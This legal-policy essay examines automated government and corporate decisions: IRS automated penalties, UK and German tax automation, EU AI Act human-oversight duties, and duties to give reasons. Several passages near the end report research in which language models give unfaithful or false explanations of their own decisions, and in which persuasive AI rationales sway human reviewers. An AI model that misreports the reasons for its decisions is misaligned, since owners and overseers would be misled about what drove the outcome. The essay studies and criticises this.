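Under the 2024 regulations, a supervisor's written approval needs no signature or specific wording, as long as the supervisor meant it as approval. *ABA Tax Section Suggests Changes to Proposed Supervisory Approval Regs*, in Tax Notes, reports that the American Bar Association's tax section had asked for digital signatures with timestamps. The IRS agreed that these might be good practice but would not require them, because every formality gives someone who owes a penalty another way to avoid it.

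### Penalties that nobody proposed

Section 6751(b) exempts a few named penalties, such as those for filing or paying late, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". The second exemption matters more because it covers more penalties as software calculates more of them.

The IRS's Automated Underreporter program compares tax returns with what banks, employers and others have reported. When it finds missing income, it can mail the taxpayer a notice proposing extra tax and a penalty, which she has 30 days to contest. If she does not, the software can also issue the notice of deficiency. If she then does not go to court within 90 days, the IRS assesses the full amount, possibly without any employee having looked at the case. A similar system runs audits by mail, and examiners' involvement in it is "eliminated entirely on no-reply cases", according to the IRS manual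 as quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Lesson from the Tax Court Supervisory Approval of Automated Penalties* (2023).

In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court held that a penalty set by a computer program without human review is exempt from supervisor approval, as Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* reports. The section requires approval by the supervisor of the individual who determined the penalty, and no individual determined this one.

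The court fined the Walquists $12,500 for repeatedly making frivolous arguments, but their petition did get a person to look at the bill. An IRS lawyer then cut the tax from $13,832 to $12,220 and the penalty from $2,766 to $2,444. Procedurally Taxing's *Some Facts About the Walquist Case Along with Some Nuance* points out that the Walquists saved $1,934 plus interest by paying a $60 filing fee. The automated bill was about 13% too high, and the IRS reduced it only after they went to court.

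Under the 2024 regulations, a penalty loses the exemption only if the taxpayer challenges it, or the underlying tax, and an IRS employee considers the challenge before the agency goes further. A letter that only asks for more time does not count. One commenter warned that the agency could therefore keep the exemption by ignoring its mail. The IRS replied that its policy is to give taxpayers full and fair consideration, and that if nobody read the letter, there would be no employee whose supervisor could approve the penalty.

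That reply fits the statute's wording. But Congress created prior approval, and for automated penalties a person now reviews the penalty only if the taxpayer replies. The National Taxpayers Union's *NTU Comments on IRS Proposed Rule for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* describes these as cases in which "the taxpayer is the first human to see the penalty".

The exemption also gives the agency a reason to remove staff. If an agent proposes a penalty, the IRS must find a supervisor, obtain written approval in time and perhaps defend that approval in court. The IRS can skip these steps if a program proposes the same penalty. Under the regulations, the exemption depends only on whether a computer program generated the notice, so a learned model that inferred carelessness from a return might qualify alongside a program that multiplies by 20%. A court might disagree, since judging carelessness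 is hardly a calculation. The Taxpayer Advocate Service has asked Congress to require an employee to determine, and a supervisor to approve, every penalty for negligence.

Congress has so far concentrated on the timing of approval. The *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act*, which the U.S. House of Representatives passed in December 2025, would require approval before the IRS sends the taxpayer any written communication about a penalty, according to BDO's *House Approves Bills to Tighten IRS Penalty Requirements, Reform Tax Court Procedures*. A Senate bill sets a slightly later deadline, before any notice that the taxpayer can appeal or take to court. It would also require approval for bans of two or ten years on claiming certain tax credits, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Chairman's Mark of the "Taxpayer Assistance and Service Act"*. IRS procedures already require approval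 for those bans, but staff do not always obtain it. The committee approved the bill on 30 July 2026, EY's *Finance Approves Tax Administration Bill* (2026) reported. Its summary mentions no change to the exemption for computers, so the bill would tighten the rule only for penalties that people propose.

### British notices without an officer

British tax law had no such exemption. Under the Taxes Management Act 1970, "an officer" could require someone to file a return and could impose certain penalties for filing late. Some taxpayers noticed that His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had long used computers for much of this work.

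In *Khan Properties* (2017), a tax tribunal cancelled a company's late-filing penalty because the Act required an officer to make the decision and a computer had made it. Other taxpayers then challenged their notices to file a return, since they could not be penalised for ignoring an invalid notice. Some won at first. In December 2019 the Upper Tribunal sided with HMRC on appeal in *Rogers and Shaw*. It held that a notice need not name the officer behind it, and that a computer may send one on an officer's authority.

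That ruling still required some involvement by an officer. Section 103 of the Finance Act 2020 removed the requirement. HMRC may now do anything that tax legislation empowers an officer to do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", with the same effect as if an officer had done it. Parliament also provided that the section had always been in force, except for people who had won on the point before 11 March 2020 and whose victories still stood on that date.

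The government had a reasonable case. Most of the disputed notices were routine, the taxpayers had usually received them, and nobody suggested that an officer reading each one would have decided differently. If the challengers had won, HMRC might have had to refund penalties to people who had filed late. Taxpayers also kept their rights of appeal.

Parliament could have solved that problem with a list of routine notices, but it covered every function of an officer, including those that call for judgement. The retrospective effect is also troubling. The word "officer" had given taxpayers an argument that a person must decide, and Parliament took it away from those who had not yet used it. A British taxpayer may still be able to ask for human intervention under the 2026 data protection rules, but again the taxpayer has to make the request.

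### Searching and debiting British bank accounts

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits, require banks to look for and report accounts that receive certain benefits and show signs that the holder may not qualify, such as savings above the limit. The department can also order a bank to deduct a debt from the account of someone who no longer receives benefits and has not agreed to repay. The Act gives the Cabinet Office, a central government department, a similar power to recover money lost to fraud against public bodies.

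A match can easily be misleading. For example, a daughter on benefits may hold her mother's savings in her own account to pay for care, and the bank's software would detect only a balance over the limit. Ministers assured Parliament that a person would always make any decision affecting someone's benefits, and the department says a match is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing.

Before it orders a deduction, the department must obtain bank statements, notify the debtor and consider her reply. It must also be satisfied that the deduction will not leave her unable to meet essential living expenses. These duties involve far more than a signature because they direct the department to the facts that matter, including some that software would struggle to weigh, such as a letter about a sick child.

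But these duties fall on the Secretary of State, and a minister's duty does not always require a person to carry it out. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make many of the Secretary of State's benefit decisions, provided that an officer is responsible for running it. The assurances in the department's codes of practice are therefore important, because they can commit officials to human decisions more explicitly than the Act's general language does. However, ministers can revise a code more easily than they can amend a statute.

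### Germany's filter

Section 155(4) of Germany's tax code, the Abgabenordnung, allows fully automated tax assessments unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. Section 88(5) governs the risk filters used to find such cases. Tax offices must have officials examine the returns that the filter flags, select other returns at random for a full check, and let officials choose cases on their own initiative. They must also regularly test whether the filter works.

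The random check is the best part of this design. If officials examined only flagged returns, they would learn how many flags were false but not how many errors the filter missed. The IRS's exemption for automated penalties includes no such check. Baum and Laux also count the limits that people set before a system runs as human involvement. The German rules provide for such limits, for officials to intervene in a case, and for later adjustments, though an official may never see a return that passes the filter.

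An official also reviews a return if the taxpayer writes in its free-text field, for instance to explain that she reads a rule differently from the tax office. The office may limit this review to the point she raised.

Many taxpayers probably overlook that the field also lets them correct data reported by others. Employers, insurers and pension funds send data about taxpayers straight to the tax office, and under section 150(7) those figures count as the taxpayer's own statements unless she enters something different. If a pension fund reports the wrong amount and she leaves the field blank, the error becomes part of her return. The filter may then have nothing to flag, because her return matches the fund's figure.

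The filters are also partly secret, because the law forbids publishing details that could help people evade tax. The reason is sound, since evaders who knew a threshold would know exactly how much they could hide. But because of the secrecy, a taxpayer cannot show that the filter should have caught her case, and she has to rely on the authority's own tests.

German legislators, like the British Parliament, had to deal with old law written for human decision-makers. An official act ordinarily expresses a person's decision, so section 155(4) treats the authority as having reached its decision when the machine finishes processing.

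### The AI Act's duty to design for oversight

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, takes another approach. Under Article 14, companies that develop systems the Act classes as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

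Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally does not require a person to approve individual decisions. As Baum and Laux describe it, Article 14 requires someone who is prepared to intervene, whereas most lawyers read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring someone whose contribution is necessary to the decision. The exception in Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely from a face or other bodily feature. The user of such a system generally may not act on a match until two people have separately verified it.

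Article 14 will protect owners less than its wide scope suggests. The high-risk list includes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, and software that assesses people's creditworthiness. The credit category exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, which leaves out most software that locks bank accounts. Law enforcement tools are another high-risk category, but according to a recital, they do not include systems for tax authorities' administrative proceedings. Simple programs that only follow rules written by people are generally not AI under the Act, and much levy software works that way.

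The duties will also apply later than planned. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) describes a compromise text that moves the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason was that standards and national authorities were not ready. The text also relaxes organisations' general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, requiring only measures to support that understanding.

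### Suspended drivers and dismissed workers

The laws that most explicitly require a human decision cover employment and platform work. They do not concern property, but a driver who loses her account also loses the income it provided.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. It covers the self-employed as well as employees, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Uber's automatic suspensions raised the question of whether a contract could make them necessary. That question would not arise under the directive, which has no exception for contracts.

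The directive also requires platforms to employ enough people for oversight, give them authority to override the software, and protect them from dismissal or discipline for using that authority. Few other rules on human review protect the reviewer's job. Even a well-trained employee is likely to confirm whatever the system proposes if she fears losing her job. A tax official whose superiors think she releases too many levies could benefit from the same protection.

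Under the rule, if software detects at three in the morning that a driver is apparently defrauding passengers, the platform must have someone on duty to approve a suspension or leave the account open. Large platforms can afford a night shift, but smaller ones may find it harder. Allowing short emergency suspensions, with a human decision within hours, would have solved this problem, though platforms would have been tempted to call every suspension an emergency.

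California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, tries to specify what the human reviewer must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes its main terms. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

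Corroboration is a better test than approval because it requires the reviewer to find evidence. Looking for it would probably have led an official to the defence contractor's overlooked protest.

Human approval can still fail if the supporting information comes from the system under review. According to SmarterArticles, Amazon measured warehouse workers' idle time with their scanners, so a manager could "corroborate" a low productivity score with the scanner log that had produced it. Baum and Laux draw a related distinction between a person who reaches a judgement independently of a machine and one who reaches it through the machine, and only the first adds a real check.

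SB 947 also has weak enforcement. Workers cannot sue, and the penalty is at most $500 per violation. An employer may argue that it did not rely primarily on a score because the score was one factor among several. In 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier version that would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they were using, so workers will learn about a system only after it has counted against them.

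### The case for leaving people out

Automatic penalty waivers are the best argument for letting software act without a person's approval, because waiving a penalty cannot wrongly penalize anyone. For years the IRS canceled certain penalties for people with a clean recent record, but only if they asked. Erin Collins, the head of the Taxpayer Advocate Service, said in Bloomberg Law's *IRS to Provide Automatic Penalty Relief Next Filing Season* (2025) that about a million eligible taxpayers a year did not get this relief, most of them on lower incomes. The IRS has since begun to apply it automatically. Current Federal Tax Developments' *The National Taxpayer Advocate's Perspective* quotes her view that relief should not depend on income, getting through by phone or having a professional adviser.

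Human discretion had favoured people who knew how to ask for it. Few of these laws explicitly distinguish decisions for the owner from decisions against her, although she doesn't need a supervisor to protect her from a cancelled penalty. They could let software make favourable decisions on its own and require a person's approval only for unfavourable ones.

Some adverse decisions also need no human approval. In *ATL & Sons* (2019), a levy case, the U.S. Tax Court upheld an automated penalty on a small company that had filed its return late. That penalty depends mainly on how many months late the return was and how many shareholders the company had, which a computer can count better than a supervisor can. The company complained that the IRS had excused it from the penalty in another year on similar facts. If so, the inconsistency came from leniency in one year, and a computer would at least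 have treated both years alike.

A law requiring a person to approve every small penalty would encourage rubber-stamping and take up time that staff could spend answering letters from people in difficulty.

The arguments for exempting automated penalties from human approval are strongest when the decision is arithmetic and the data are reliable, and weaker when the outcome depends on facts the agency doesn't have. A taxpayer who underpaid can escape the 20% penalty by showing that she had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, perhaps because she followed an accountant's advice. A program can calculate the shortfall exactly without any information about that advice. Lawmakers would do better to base exemptions on what the authority must judge than on whether the decision was automated.

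### One mistake under three kinds of rule

Suppose a pension fund reports a stranger's pension under a woman's tax number, so that she seems to have hidden $30,000.

Under a signature rule like section 6751(b), an agent might propose a penalty and a supervisor approve it because the fund's report supports both decisions. The signature is valid however briefly the supervisor looked, and the law would not require it if software had found the discrepancy. The rule's strength is that a missing approval cancels the penalty. This gives the agency a strong reason to get the paperwork right, but it also helps people like the Battats, who might have escaped a penalty because of a ten-day delay unrelated to whether they deserved it.

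A routing rule like Germany's would send her return to an official if the amount looked odd or if she wrote in the free-text field. Most people would notice an extra $30,000, but not everyone checks figures that the tax office already has. If neither happened, only the random check could bring in a person. She could still object to the assessment, but she would find it hard to complain about the routing because she could not see the filter.

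If Article 14's design duty applied to tax, the official overseeing the software would understand its weaknesses and have the power to reverse any result, but might still never open her file. The wrong assessment could have gone through even if the developer and the tax office had complied fully, with training records and a working stop button to prove it. Regulators can enforce such a duty across thousands of cases at once, and it might have led the developer to test for mismatched numbers, but she would need some other right to have her own case reviewed.

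Corroboration would probably catch the mistake, because an official who asked the pension fund for her contract would find that none existed. No tax authority could check every discrepancy this way, but it could do so before taking money from someone who has never replied, since the letters may not have reached them.

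## Reasons an owner can use

The woman with a stranger's pension on her tax record can correct the mistake only if she learns that the pension raised her bill. If the letter gave just a total and a due date, she would search through her own payslips. Many legal systems therefore require authorities to state the grounds of their decisions, an obligation called the duty to give reasons.

*Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) explains that authorities must give reasons so that citizens can understand a decision and contest it. Written reasons also let a court test the grounds for the decision. For example, a judge who knows that the tax office relied on a pension fund's report can ask to see the report. Once an authority has written down its grounds, it should not be able to defend the bill on different ones later. Having to write reasons may also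 change the decision, because an official who cannot think of a good reason may drop the case.

### How far the duty reaches

The strictest rule holding an agency to its stated reasons comes from a US case. Managers of a utility company bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC cited court precedents on managers' duties and refused to let the managers exchange those shares for stock in the new company, as other holders could. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that the precedents did not support the order and declined to uphold it on any ground that the SEC had not relied on.

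The SEC then reissued the order with better reasons and won in 1947, so the managers got a proper argument but still lost the shares. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a paper on what decision records should contain, follows the rule up to its 2020 restatement, under which an agency may later elaborate on the reason it originally gave but may not add new ones. The Supreme Court wanted to keep agencies accountable and to spare the people who sue them from having to contest changing reasons.

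How much this rule helps American taxpayers depends on the type of dispute. When the Tax Court reviews a hearing about a levy, it generally upholds the IRS only on the grounds that the hearing officer gave. When the dispute is about the tax itself, the court works out the right amount on its own, so the agency's original reasons matter less. Section 7522 of the tax code requires IRS notices to describe the basis for the tax, but an inadequate description does not invalidate a notice. An owner can, however, defeat a penalty because a supervisor's approval is missing.

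Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a duty to give reasons in the right to good administration. According to Brandes, the Court of Justice requires a clear and unequivocal explanation, and treats missing or inadequate reasons as a defect separate from whether the decision was right. An owner may therefore be able to overturn a decision without first proving it wrong. But Article 41 binds only the EU's own institutions. The Court applies a similar principle to national authorities when they carry out EU law, which helps owners more with customs duties and VAT than with national income tax.

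English common law has no general duty to give reasons. The House of Lords, then the highest court, said so in *Doody* (1993), even as it required the Home Secretary to explain how long life prisoners had to serve. Courts ask whether fairness requires reasons in the particular setting. Statutes require reasons in many settings, but where none does, an owner may have to win an argument about fairness before she learns why the authority acted. Brandes also cites the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe's warning that public bodies may justify automated decisions after the fact. Cobbe thinks the law may need a way for the official named as decision-maker to show that she did not simply adopt the computer's output.

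Section 39 of Germany's administrative procedure act requires authorities to give the main factual and legal grounds for written decisions. One exception covers decisions that an authority issues in large numbers or with the help of automatic equipment, if the circumstances of the case do not call for reasons. Section 121 of the tax code has the same exception.

The exception makes sense for a yearly dog tax bill, which needs no explanation. It is harder to defend when software has departed from what the owner declared, though she could still argue that her circumstances call for reasons. Both provisions date from the 1970s, when computers mostly calculated and printed what officials had already decided. The words "automatic equipment" now also cover software that makes the decision.

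German authorities may also supply missing reasons late, even during a court case, until the last stage at which a court examines the facts. This keeps correct bills from being cancelled over paperwork. The law excuses an owner who missed a deadline because the reasons were missing. But late reasons weaken the commitment, because whoever writes them has already read the owner's arguments.

Organisations can also meet a detailed duty to give reasons without explaining their decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they restrict content or accounts. Brandes examined one published statement from each of 25 platforms. In 18, the free text did not explain why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, a language model did the first coding, and the statements come from platforms rather than banks or tax offices.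 Still, the findings suggest that a form with compulsory fields is not enough to make an organisation explain itself.

### Explaining an algorithm's decision

The leading European case on explaining automated decisions is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's software had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, although the operator had refused her based on a profile with the opposite result.

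Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that CK had not received this information, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought the agency had done enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what information the agency had to give her.

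An expert in Vienna had proposed extensive disclosure. The agency would hand over her data, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It would also provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

The Court of Justice chose a different standard, holding that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. It linked this standard to the right to contest a decision, which is hard to use without knowing the reasons for the decision.

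For owners, "actually" is the most useful word in the judgment. The first explanation CK received was short and clear, but it described a calculation that could not have produced the refusal. The Court held that the agency had to explain the difference between the two results.

The agency had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the allegedly secret material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally refused access if it would compromise a trade secret. As *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out, consumers still cannot demand such material directly. The procedure is fair but slow, since the Court of Justice gave its answer more than five years after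 CK won her first ruling.

The right to this explanation is firmly established only for solely automated decisions, which since *SCHUFA* can include a credit agency's score. A bank whose analyst takes a real part in the decision may therefore owe its customer less of an explanation than a bank that relies entirely on software.

Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final choice. Someone seriously affected can then ask the organisation to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This would help a family asked to repay benefits. It would seldom help with a frozen account or a levy, because the high-risk list leaves out most of the software used for these. Owners may also have to wait until the Act's postponed duties begin.

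France restricts the software that authorities may use for fully automated decisions. In 2018 its Constitutional Council considered a law that let authorities make individual decisions solely by algorithm. The Council held that the authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked in her case. An authority therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval, or on one whose principles it has to keep secret, for instance to protect investigations.

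The ruling does not exclude machine learning. An authority could train a model, stop it from changing, test it, and have officials approve each new version. It is less clear that anyone could then explain a large model's treatment of one person "in detail", because freezing a model does not make it easier to understand.

An American court reached a similar result through property law. Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, and it used these ratings in dismissals. SAS kept its method secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed their union's claim to go to trial because the teachers had a constitutionally protected property interest in their jobs, which the district could not take away without a fair procedure. A typing error or a fault in the code could have produced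 a wrong score, and teachers had no way to find the mistake.

The judge thought the proper remedy was to stop the district from basing such decisions on a secret algorithm, not to make SAS publish its code. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. An owner could make the same argument about a levy, where the property interest is more obvious than in a job. But the ruling came from one trial court before any trial, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

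### Three notices about one frozen account

Suppose the customer whose bank locked her account after an unusual transfer had paid a roofer €6,000 from a new phone, and the software locked her account because the roofer's bank account was only two weeks old.

A bank might tell an account owner only that it has restricted her account because of unusual activity. She can contest the lock, but she has to guess its cause. She may send payslips to prove where the money came from when nobody doubted that. A judge could check whether the contract allows the bank to lock accounts, but the bank would have given no specific reason for the judge to examine.

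Or the bank might list the factors its software considered, including the size of the payment, the new phone and the new payee. She could then correct a wrong entry and send in the roofer's invoice. If the list included her nationality, she could object that the bank had no business using it. But even a full, accurate list would be hard to use, because she couldn't tell which factor mattered. American credit law deals with this problem for refused loans, though not for frozen accounts. Lenders must disclose all the principal reasons, and these must "relate only to those factors actually scored", according to the official commentary quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

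The bank could also tell her that it would not have locked the account if the roofer's account had been older. Specialists call this a counterfactual explanation, the kind the Court of Justice suggested. She can then dispute the account's age, perhaps by showing that the roofer has had it since 2019. If the bank is right about the age, she can explain that the roofer has just changed banks. She can also challenge the rule, because a bank that treats every new account as suspicious will lock out the customers of many honest new businesses.

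The bank will object that fraudsters could learn from the same letter. That is a good reason to leave out the exact threshold, but if the letter names the fact, she can answer it without knowing whether the threshold is 30 days or 90.

A true reason can still leave an owner unable to change the decision if it was not the only reason. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for American public housing with assets over the limit and a home of its own, either of which bars the family. A language model, given the rules and the application, correctly explained that the assets were too high. But if the family reduced its assets and applied again, the authority would refuse it again because of the home.

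Arunkumar V tested how well 20 language models explained refusals under seven sets of rules, covering computer access and American benefits. Many refusals had more than one independent reason. In 37% of the explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, an applicant who fixed everything mentioned would still have been refused. The strongest models did much better, giving the applicant a fix that could work in 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons.

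For decisions that follow fixed rules, however, a program can work out the reasons without a language model. It can reapply the rules, changing one fact at a time, to find every change that would reverse the result. A language model could then put the answer into plain words. Arunkumar V likewise recommends building explanations of eligibility decisions from the rules and judging them by whether acting on them works.

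### Reasons written after the fact

Explanation is harder when a language model makes the decision itself. An official can ask the model why it flagged an account and receive a fluent answer in seconds. The model generates that answer as it generates any other text, so the answer need not describe what led to the flag. The *Chenery* rule guards against reasons that lawyers invent later, so courts applying it look closely at when an agency gave its reasons. But a model can produce a false reason at the same time as the decision, and the file will look in order. Brandes makes the same point about formal checks on records, which a false record can pass as easily as a true one.

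Researchers have begun to measure how often such explanations are true, though not for levies or frozen accounts. They usually change the facts and check whether the model's answer changes as its explanation implies.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on tasks such as predicting a patient's heart disease or a person's income. Other models then predicted how each one would answer a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation. The explanations improved predictions for every model, closing 11% to 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. But in 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it avoided active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

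An owner who received such an explanation would prepare the wrong defence. She might argue at length about a principle irrelevant to her case.

Models have also done badly at explaining what would have to change for their answer to be different, which is the explanation that would help the bank customer most. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether a house was worth more than $1.5 million, and then what would have to be different for the answer to change. The models could nearly always describe a house that reversed their answer, but they often exaggerated the changes. OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house allowed, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually suggested one that was too small. An owner who followed that advice would still be refused.

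Those models are now old, and larger ones do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on classifying short texts. With each doubling in model size, the share of a model's proposed changes to the text that reversed its own answer rose by about 12 percentage points. Asking a model to identify the key evidence first made its explanations look more like a human's but less faithful to its behaviour. An authority that judged explanations by how sensible they sounded would therefore sometimes choose the less faithful ones.

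Some false reasons are easy to catch. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small models choose between short profiles and name what the rejected ones lacked. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact that the model said was missing. The equivalent for an owner would be a refusal for not sending a document that she had already sent. If the agency names the document, she can point to it, which she could not do if the agency told her only that her file was incomplete.

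People also misreport their reasons. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that officials often cannot say accurately what influenced them, and that administrative law has dealt with this by requiring them to reason in writing. On this view, it is unfair to expect software to explain itself more accurately than officials can. This is a good argument against banning models because their explanations are imperfect. But a supervisor can question an official about a doubtful reason, and the official may lose her job for inventing one.

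Software has the advantage that an authority can run it again with one fact changed, whereas a tax officer who has already seen a file cannot be expected to decide it afresh. The authority can remove the stranger's pension from the record and see whether the flag disappears. Doing this before sending the letter could keep it from giving the owner a reason that made no difference. The test is possible only if the authority has kept the exact version of the model and the data it used, and the test does not show that the reason was lawful.

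### When the reviewer reads the reasons

The official who decides whether to uphold an action often reads the same explanation as the owner, and a persuasive explanation may make her more likely to uphold it. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on grant-style proposals rather than property. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 other screeners judged 48 entries in a global health competition run by MIT Solve, which funds social projects. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from the model GPT-4 to pass or fail an entry, and some saw the recommendations with a written rationale.

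Screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those who worked alone. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which a screener could check. On subjective criteria, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, and the effect was as strong for experts as for the others. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), the team's later conference paper, covers 3,002 decisions and reports that the rationales led screeners to follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions over recommendations alone.

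A newer version of the study is less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with narratives did not. Screeners who read the narratives were particularly likely to follow wrong advice to reject an entry, and so turned down ideas that an expert panel would have let through. Another experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), also found that narrative explanations somewhat increased people's reliance on AI without substantially changing their accuracy.

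Whether a levy would cause hardship is closer to the subjective criteria in the Harvard study than to the objective ones. A fluent paragraph about why the debtor can afford to pay could well sway an official deciding that question. But the experiment did not reproduce officials' knowledge of their field, their legal duties or the possibility of hearing from the owner.

The owner needs reasons to contest a decision, so the authority should not withhold them. It could instead give the official different material. In the first version of the study, screeners who clicked through more of the AI's advice to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, though they may have clicked because they already had doubts. An official who forms a view from the bank statements and the owner's letter before reading the model's argument at least has something to compare it with.

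## Who asks for review, and whether enforcement waits

An owner who knows the reasons for a decision still has to ask for a review, and some owners drop out at each step. If nine in ten wronged owners received the notice, nine in ten of those understood it, and nine in ten of those replied by the deadline, only about 73 in 100 would get a review. Those owners would have to manage without the money until the review ended, unless the law delayed enforcement.

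### From the letter to the objection

Britain's direct recovery of debts lets HMRC take unpaid tax from a bank account without first going to court. HMRC tells the bank to hold the money and sends the taxpayer a copy of the notice. Under HMRC's *Your rights and responsibilities*, the taxpayer can object on only five grounds: that she has already paid, that she owed nothing when she got the notice, that the account was not hers, that someone else has a right to money in it, or that the hold would cause "exceptional hardship".

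HMRC must receive the objection in writing, by signed-for post, within 30 days of the date on the notice. A woman who phones on day 25 to say she paid last month has not objected, even if the call prompts someone to check.

Requiring signed-for post provides proof of when an objection arrived, and limiting the grounds for objection stops people from reopening old arguments about the tax itself. But each rule will also shut out some people with good cases, probably starting with those who are ill or frightened.

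Authorities tend to read silence as refusal. HMRC's June 2026 consultation, *Proposals to tackle lower value tax debts*, describes a minority who "repeatedly choose to not engage". Each year debt collection agencies hand back more than 750,000 small debts, worth over £2 billion in total, that they could not collect. Many of the debtors are surely ignoring the letters, but others have moved, are in hospital or have stopped opening their post, and HMRC's records may not distinguish the two groups.

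### Whether the money stays put

Suspensive effect means that enforcement stops while a challenge is pending. Without it, an owner who wins may already have missed the rent or closed her business.

The argument against making enforcement wait for review is that anyone could then put off paying by objecting. Many states reach a compromise like Germany's, where an objection suspends most official orders but not tax demands. The taxpayer has to pay unless the tax office or a court suspends collection, which it should do if it seriously doubts that the demand is lawful or if collecting would cause undue hardship.

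A bank hold is another compromise. Under direct recovery, the money stays at the bank until the objection and any county court appeal are over, according to the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works for British taxpayers who cannot afford advice. The owner cannot spend the money during that time, so the hold protects her well enough if she has other savings but is much less useful if she was about to pay a builder.

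Laws that grant human review often don't specify whether enforcement must wait for it. Article 22 of the GDPR lets a bank customer contest an automated lock on her account, but it does not require the bank to unlock the account during the review. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by the researcher Kerry Thornhill on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions, proposed protection against avoidable harm during a review and reviewers who can change the outcome. Colorado has not adopted the proposal.

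### The Mathews test

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires before a person suffers a loss. George Eldridge received federal disability benefits until officials concluded, from a questionnaire and medical reports, that he was no longer disabled. He could get a full hearing only after the payments stopped, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough.

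Under the test, a court weighs three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will produce an error, and the probable value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards. The Court reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on poverty, that medical reports are a fairly reliable basis for a decision, and that Eldridge would get the missing payments if he won his hearing. In dissent, Justice William Brennan pointed out that Eldridge's family had already lost their house to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

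Automation makes small sums worth taking because it removes most of the cost of collecting them. Among individuals who owe HMRC less than £5,000, the average debt is about £950, which rarely justifies a court case or a visit from an enforcement agent. A person who can't pay a small debt may have almost nothing else, so the size of the sum is a poor measure of the harm, though a judge may see it as a reason to require few procedural protections.

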